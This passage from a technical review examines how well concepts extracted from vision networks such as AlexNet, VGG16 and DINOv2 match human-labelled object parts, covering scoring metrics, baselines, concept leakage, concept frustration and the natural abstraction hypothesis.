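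Purity is the share of a concept's labelled pixels that fall in its most frequent part. The merged concept scores 80% only because the body makes up 80% of the dog. A concept that merged two parts of equal size would score about 50%.

Mutual information measures how much a pixel's concept tells us about its part:

I = Σ p(c, part) log [p(c, part) / (p(c) p(part))]

Here p(c, part) is the share of labelled pixels that have concept status c (inside or outside the region) and belong to that part. Dividing by the average entropy of the two labellings gives a score from 0 to 1. The merged concept scores almost 0 because it covers about the same share of the head as of the body, so knowing that a pixel is inside it doesn't help tell head from body.

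### How much agreement arises by chance

Heads tend to be in the upper half of a photograph, so a concept that responded to that area regardless of its content would overlap with many heads. Tredowicz and colleagues use two baselines to account for this. The first shifts each picture's part outlines by a random amount. The second compares the concept regions from one picture with the part outlines from another picture of the same class, which keeps the typical positions and removes only the match between regions and outlines from the same picture.

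The method divides each picture into regions that help predict whether the transformer will assign a given class. On 100 labelled beagle pictures, the normalised mutual information between these regions and the human parts was 0.116, compared with 0.007 for both baselines. For school buses it was 0.096, with baselines of 0.008 and 0.009. The regions therefore match human parts far more closely than position alone would explain, but the agreement is still low.

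Tredowicz and colleagues also tested PDiscoFormer, another transformer-based method, on the school buses. When the number of parts increased from 8 to 25, mutual information rose from 0.088 to 0.171, while purity fell from 0.61 to 0.56. Extracting more concepts from a wider network than from a narrower one could therefore make the wider network look better on mutual information and worse on purity.

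The scores also vary randomly between fits. They fitted their own method to the same beagle classifier three times from different random starts, and the scores ranged from 0.086 to 0.167. The highest score was almost twice the lowest, so comparing network sizes with a single fit for each would be close to useless.

### Which parts have matching channels

In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) looked for 105 parts of 16 kinds of object, taken from PASCAL-Part. They mainly studied a version of AlexNet trained further on object detection.

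The researchers gave the network a lot of help. They used pictures from its training set, cropped to the object. For each channel and part, they fitted a formula that moved and resized the channel's active area to match the part's bounding box. They also searched for the best combination of channels for each part. A detection was correct if its IoU with the box was at least 0.4, and a part counted as present if its average precision, which penalises both missed parts and false alarms, exceeded 30%.

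Only 34 of the 105 parts passed. For 71 parts, some combination of channels found more than half of the examples, but many of these combinations also responded to other things. Large parts usually scored higher than small ones. For instance, a cat's head had an average precision of 59.1%, and its tail only 6.1%. Without the resizing, the average for the best single channels fell from 19.0% to 6.1%.

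Several networks were compared in the same way. VGG16 has 13 convolutional layers, with 512 channels in the last one, while AlexNet has 5, with 256 channels in the last one.

| Training task | AlexNet, average precision (%) | VGG16, average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | 23.2 | 22.1 |
| ImageNet classification, then object detection | 24.2 | 26.1 |
| Scene recognition | 18.1 | Not tested |

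VGG16, the larger network, did slightly worse than AlexNet with one kind of training and slightly better with the other. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute VGG16's advantage in object detection to its better performance, not its depth. Training AlexNet to recognise scenes instead of objects had a larger effect than replacing it with VGG16, so the match with human parts depends heavily on whether those parts help with the task.

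PASCAL-Part doesn't label everything a channel might respond to, so two annotators also examined channels by eye. For each object class, they looked at the ten pictures that most activated each of the 256 channels in AlexNet's last layer. A channel counted as responding to a concept if the highlighted areas showed the same thing in at least seven of the ten pictures. On average, 7% of channels responded to a part of the object, 3% to background and 10% to something else, such as a colour, a piece of a part or several parts together. The annotators couldn't identify a concept for most channels.

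The result is different if we consider only the channels that matter for recognition. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues set each channel to zero and measured how much the class score fell. About 9 of the 256 channels made a clear difference for a typical class, and 40% of those 9 were part detectors. Removing these few channels together lowered the average score of 69.2 by 48.6 points, while removing all the others lowered it by 28.8. A comparison of network sizes should therefore weight concepts by their effect on the output. Otherwise a wide network could appear to have few human parts just because many of its channels have little effect.

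The researchers also blacked out individual body parts in the pictures. Hiding the torso made horses and cows much harder to recognize but had less effect on cats and dogs. They suggest this is because pet photographs are often close-ups and dogs' bodies differ a lot between breeds. If so, a clean concept of a dog's body is less useful to a classifier than one of its head, whatever the network's size.

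### How similar the directions for body parts are

A network might also reproduce relationships between human parts, such as a hand being closer to an arm than to an eye. Schwalbe (2021) tested this in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* by fitting directions for legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes in AlexNet, VGG16 and Mask R-CNN, a large object detector.

The average cosine between the directions for any two parts was never negative. Hands were relatively similar to arms and feet to legs, while eyes were the least like the other parts. The directions differed more in later layers, where they also generally located the parts better. Some of the similarity between parts may come from the labels. Schwalbe generated them from skeleton points marked on the photographs, using lines for the arms and dots at the wrists for the hands, so the labels for hands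 and arms probably overlap.

The "size" in her title is the height of the person in pixels, not the size of the network. In the best layers, directions fitted only to people at one distance from the camera had a cosine above 0.7 with directions fitted to people at all distances, so the networks seem to represent near and distant legs in much the same way. But 0.7 is well below 1, so a study of dogs should use the same range of head sizes for every network.

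Mask R-CNN located body parts much better than the two classifiers. This can't be attributed to its size, because it was also trained on a different task, took larger images as input, and was trained on the same dataset the probe images came from.

Schwalbe also found that the original Net2Vec method had average IoUs below 0.05 for object parts, and that a detector that marks every pixel of every picture as the part can do equally well. This trivial detector would be a useful third baseline for judging low scores.

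### Merged concepts

When a concept covers both head and body, the first possible cause to check is the extraction method. In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on PartImageNet. Their method assigns each position in a picture to exactly one of 1,024 concepts and uses at most 16 concepts per picture. In a photograph of a kite (the bird), it separated the head, body, wings, feet and tail. The other methods covered larger areas with one concept or spread into the background.

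One of those methods, ProtoQuant, used the same frozen transformer, DINOv2, so its merging is weak evidence of what DINOv2 can separate. Across the six label-free methods that used DINOv2, normalised mutual information with the human parts ranged from 0.50 to 0.70. These figures are not comparable with those for AtomEx, because Pardyl and colleagues first named each concept after the part it covered most and used a much wider range of objects. But with a spread of 0.20 within one network, a method could easily favour one network size over another by accident.

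Three checks, made in order, narrow down the cause of a merged concept:

1. Extract more concepts from the same network. If the head and body separate, the original number was too low.
2. Use probe images that show the parts apart, such as close-ups of heads and dogs whose heads are out of frame. If the parts separate now, the original photographs were the problem.
3. Fit a direction for "head" from labels, using these balanced images, and test it on new ones. This can find a head direction that accounts for too little of the variation for an unsupervised method to pick up.

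If the third check also fails, a linear readout probably can't separate the parts in this layer. Repeating the checks at several widths would help to choose between the two remaining explanations. If the layer has too few channels, widening it should separate the parts without any change to the training images. If the parts merge because the training images nearly always show them together, they should stay merged at every width but separate when training includes more images of heads or bodies alone. The toy models suggest that real networks may fall between these cases, because a wide layer might use a channel for a small difference that a narrow layer would drop.

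### Split concepts

The opposite mismatch, where several concepts fall within one labeled part, often comes from labels that are too coarse. For beagles, three of the five regions that counted as evidence in AtomEx had 85–92% of their pixels inside the head. PartImageNet++ has only one label for a beagle's head, so a score that expects one concept per part would count two of the three as errors, even if one covers the ears and another the muzzle.

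Tredowicz and colleagues measure splitting with an effective number of concepts, exp(−Σ q_i log q_i), where q_i is the share of the part's covered pixels that belongs to concept i. Three equal shares give 3, while shares of 80%, 10% and 10% give 1.9. The effective number was 2.9 for the beagle's head and 1.0 for the bus's wheels.

The human annotators in the AlexNet study also named finer parts than those in the PASCAL-Part dataset. They found channels for a bicycle's hub, spokes and tyre, and for a bottle's neck, shoulder and base, none of which are in the dataset. For several animals they preferred "belly" or "back" to the dataset's "torso". Altogether they identified 29 parts that the dataset lacked.

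Part labels don't explain every mismatch between concepts and parts. Pardyl and colleagues accept that the labels may be coarser than their concepts, but they also list splitting objects too finely and grouping unrelated things as failures of their method. A concept may also split by appearance, with one version for black ears and another for brown, as the window concepts did in Sharma's aircraft study.

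Finer parts can be distinguished from variants of the same part by where the concepts appear. Concepts for finer parts, such as an ear and a muzzle, should appear in different places on the same dog. Concepts for variants, such as black ears and brown ears, should appear in the same place on different dogs. To confirm that the labels are too coarse, the analyst can have people outline ears and muzzles in a few hundred pictures and check whether the concepts match the outlines better than chance.

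A comparison across network sizes should count finer parts and variants separately. An increase in finer parts with width would suggest that the extra channels represent new detail, while an increase in variants would be consistent with the channels holding near copies. Either increase would lower the IoU with "head", which could be mistaken for a loss of human concepts even if entanglement had not increased. The comparison also has to rule out differences in the number of extracted concepts, since extracting more concepts can split parts on its own.

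### Concepts read from outside their region

A concept can match a part's outline perfectly and still depend on pixels elsewhere. The receptive field of a position over a bird's tail includes the body, so the network might detect a red tail partly from the body's red pixels. Overlap scores can't reveal this because they measure only where a concept is active, not which pixels made it active.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, studied this in networks that first predict named concepts and then use only those predictions to choose a class. They call the smallest set of pixels needed to determine a concept its local region. Their leakage measure keeps this region fixed and searches for the change elsewhere that alters the prediction most:

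leakage = (1/k) Σ_j max |g_j(x′) − g_j(x)|

Here k is the number of concepts, g_j(x) is the predicted probability of concept j in picture x, and x′ must be identical to x inside the local region of j. A leakage of 0 means that changes outside the region don't affect the prediction, and 1 means that they can completely reverse it.

Researchers trained convolutional networks with three to seven layers to identify triangles and squares at fixed places in a picture. The shapes were independent of one another. Every network was perfectly accurate, yet leakage was at least 0.4 in all of them and above 0.9 in those with seven layers. The seven-layer networks still had a leakage of 1.0 when the researchers held either the number of parameters or the receptive field constant across depths. This is one of the few experiments on convolutional networks that isolate the effect of depth.

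That trend may show only that deeper networks are easier to fool with tailored patterns, not that they normally rely on neighbouring shapes. The search for x′ can use patterns that no photograph would contain. When Raman and colleagues simply covered a different shape in the same study, the prediction of a seven-layer network with a leakage of 1.0 changed by an average of only 0.05, compared with 0.50 when they covered the relevant shape.

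In real photographs of birds, the predictions for a concept changed by 0.113 when the researchers covered its own part and by 0.107 when they covered an unrelated one. In one example, covering the tail didn't change the predicted tail colour. The gap was larger for photographs of everyday objects such as bowls and spoons, where the predictions changed by 0.144 and 0.095 respectively.

Correlated concepts make this behaviour almost unavoidable. Suppose each of s clues is present with probability at least β, and whenever a clue is present, the tail is red with probability at least 1 − α. Raman and colleagues prove that a predictor can then detect red tails without looking at the tail, with an error of at most

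α + (1 − β)^s

The second term is the chance that no clue is present, if the clues occur independently. With α = 0.05, β = 0.3 and ten clues, the error is at most 0.08. A network with that error rate would seem to have a good concept for red tails.

Training on more varied combinations of concepts reduced the effect of changing the other concepts in a picture. Stronger penalties on the weights and training against pictures designed to fool the network did not bring leakage below 0.6 without reducing accuracy. The researchers recommend smaller models and designs that give each concept more room in the representation, but their evidence for the second suggestion is mixed. On the shapes, representing each concept by a vector instead of a single number lowered leakage from 1.0 to 0.72 but raised the effect of covering another shape from 0.05 to 0.36.

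For an ordinary classifier, the corresponding test measures the "dog's head" reading at positions over the head, first with the body covered and then with an equal area of background covered. If covering the body changes the reading more, the reading depends partly on the body. Repeating this with ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, and with ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, would show whether the trend with depth extends to natural changes in real photographs. Width must also be tested separately, because extra channels don't enlarge the receptive field but might make it easier to separate evidence from the head and body.

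### Patterns without a name

A concept that matches no part may still have an obvious name. In AtomEx, one region for school buses covered the road, and 98% of it lay outside every labelled part because PartImageNet++ has no label for roads. Asking people to name the concept solves such cases. Concepts that affect the output but that nobody can name are harder. In the AlexNet study, 18% of the channels that mattered for recognition had no nameable concept.

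*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect when a set of named concepts lacks one that the task needs. The paper gives the example of somebody who believes the Earth is flat and uses two concepts, distance from the North Pole and distance from the South Pole. Along the Earth's surface, moving closer to one pole means moving farther from the other. But a traveller who descends towards the Earth's centre gets closer to both, which makes no sense without a third concept, depth.

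For dogs, the missing concept might be "close-up". Heads and bodies usually appear together, so their directions might have a similarity of 0.5. An unnamed direction for close-ups might have a similarity of 0.8 with the head and −0.7 with the body. The product is −0.56, which has the opposite sign to the similarity between head and body. The frustration of a pair is the largest absolute value of any such opposite-sign product among all the unnamed directions, or 0 if there are none. The unnamed directions come from a sparse autoencoder.

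Ordinary cosines didn't work well for this, so Parisini and colleagues use a similarity that gives weight only to changes that affect the task:

similarity(a, b) = aᵀFb / √(aᵀFa · bᵀFb), where F is the average of p(1 − p)ggᵀ

The average covers images for which a small classifier, trained on the activations, gives uncertain predictions. For each image, p is the classifier's probability for one of two classes, and g lists how fast the classifier's score changes with each channel.

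If g is the same for every image, frustration is always 0, because all similarities are either 1 or −1 and their signs can never contradict each other. This happens at the end of a ResNet when the analyst uses the network's own output, for the same reason that a TCAV score there can only be 0 or 1. Parisini and colleagues avoid this problem because their small classifier has a hidden layer.

In 600 artificial datasets, frustration was higher when the researchers planted a hidden concept that contradicted the known ones. A version of the measure based on ordinary cosines did not reliably detect the hidden concept. The researchers then tried to distinguish gulls from terns using activations from a CLIP transformer. One model learned the concepts "white upperparts" and "gull-like shape", and another also learned "solid wing pattern". Adding the third concept reduced the frustration between the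 first two. The evidence from real photographs is limited, since the test used ten overlapping splits of one dataset and gave a p-value of 0.0488.

Comparing network sizes with this method requires the same number of autoencoder concepts for every network. Frustration depends on the most contradictory direction, so a longer list is more likely to produce a large value by chance. If frustration then disappears in larger networks, that would suggest that the smaller ones represented the named concepts poorly, while frustration at every size would suggest that people's list of concepts lacks something useful for the task. Counting the unnamed concepts that have a large effect on the output at each size would also help.

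### Dog heads and car fronts

It is sometimes unclear whether a mismatch is a defect. For example, a feature that responded to both dog heads and car fronts, like the InceptionV1 channel for cats and cars, could plausibly be interpreted in two ways.

A feature that responds to both animal faces and car fronts could represent two things that share a direction to save space, because they rarely appear in the same picture. Or it could represent a single category that people don't use, such as "two round shapes above a horizontal bar", which fits both eyes above a mouth and headlights above a bumper. The training data may never have required anything more specific at that layer, because later layers can combine the feature with fur or metal.

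The same question arises for a channel in the AlexNet study that responded to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that the channel may respond to a more general pattern that people don't notice. All three parts support the object, and because the researchers cropped the pictures to the object, all three would usually appear near the bottom edge.

Several tests could separate the two interpretations:

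- Trace the feature's inputs in the previous layer, as Hesse and colleagues did for clocks and cauliflowers. Largely separate inputs for dogs and cars favour a storage compromise, while shared inputs favour a single category.
- Show the network new objects with the same arrangement, such as an electrical socket or a cartoon face. A single category should respond to many of these, whereas a compromise between dogs and cars has no particular reason to.
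- Widen the layer without changing the data. A storage compromise should become less common, but a category that is good enough for the task can remain.
- Keep the width fixed and add training images in which the shared category leads to mistakes. This gives the network a reason to divide the category.

None of these is decisive alone. For example, shared inputs could themselves come from a compromise one layer earlier, and a wider network might divide a useful category just because it has room for more detail.

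### The natural abstraction hypothesis

These comparisons raise the broader question of whether networks should be expected to learn human concepts. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth has done much to develop, they should, because the world's structure makes some summaries of it far more useful than others. Capable learners of many kinds should therefore converge on roughly the same concepts, including the ones people use. If this is true, large networks may become easier to interpret as they improve. Freiesleben, however, suspects that most concepts useful for prediction are not human ones.

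The part studies modestly support the hypothesis. Networks trained without part labels still developed channels for wheels and heads, and the regions in AtomEx follow human outlines far better than chance. But the networks didn't arrive at these parts independently of people, who took the photographs, usually with the object in the middle, and chose the classes. AlexNet matched fewer object parts when it was trained to recognise scenes, which suggests that some of the agreement comes from the task people set.

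Mismatches are weak evidence against the hypothesis for similar reasons. The hypothesis doesn't predict that each concept will have its own channel, or that a network will place the border between head and body exactly where an annotator did. A network may split the head into several concepts because the human label is coarse, or merge the head and body because the photographs always show both. The most relevant mismatches are concepts that have no human name, strongly affect the output, persist when the extraction method and probe images change, and appear in many separately trained networks. Such concepts would suggest that networks converge on something other than human concepts.

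Network size matters here because the hypothesis is about capable learners, and it suggests that agreement with human parts should increase with capability, at least once the labels are fine enough. The curve Hubinger attributes to Olah allows for agreement to decline later, when models begin to use concepts that people lack. Comparing AlexNet with VGG16 doesn't show which prediction is right, because which network matched human parts better depended on the training task. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 appear to share most of their concepts, but this doesn't show that the concepts match human parts, since two networks can share concepts that no person would recognise.

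Researchers could also make the hypothesis impossible to test by treating every match as support and every mismatch as a sign that the network isn't capable enough yet. To avoid this, they could decide before training which parts they expect to find, how closely the concepts must match them, and how the match should change with network size.
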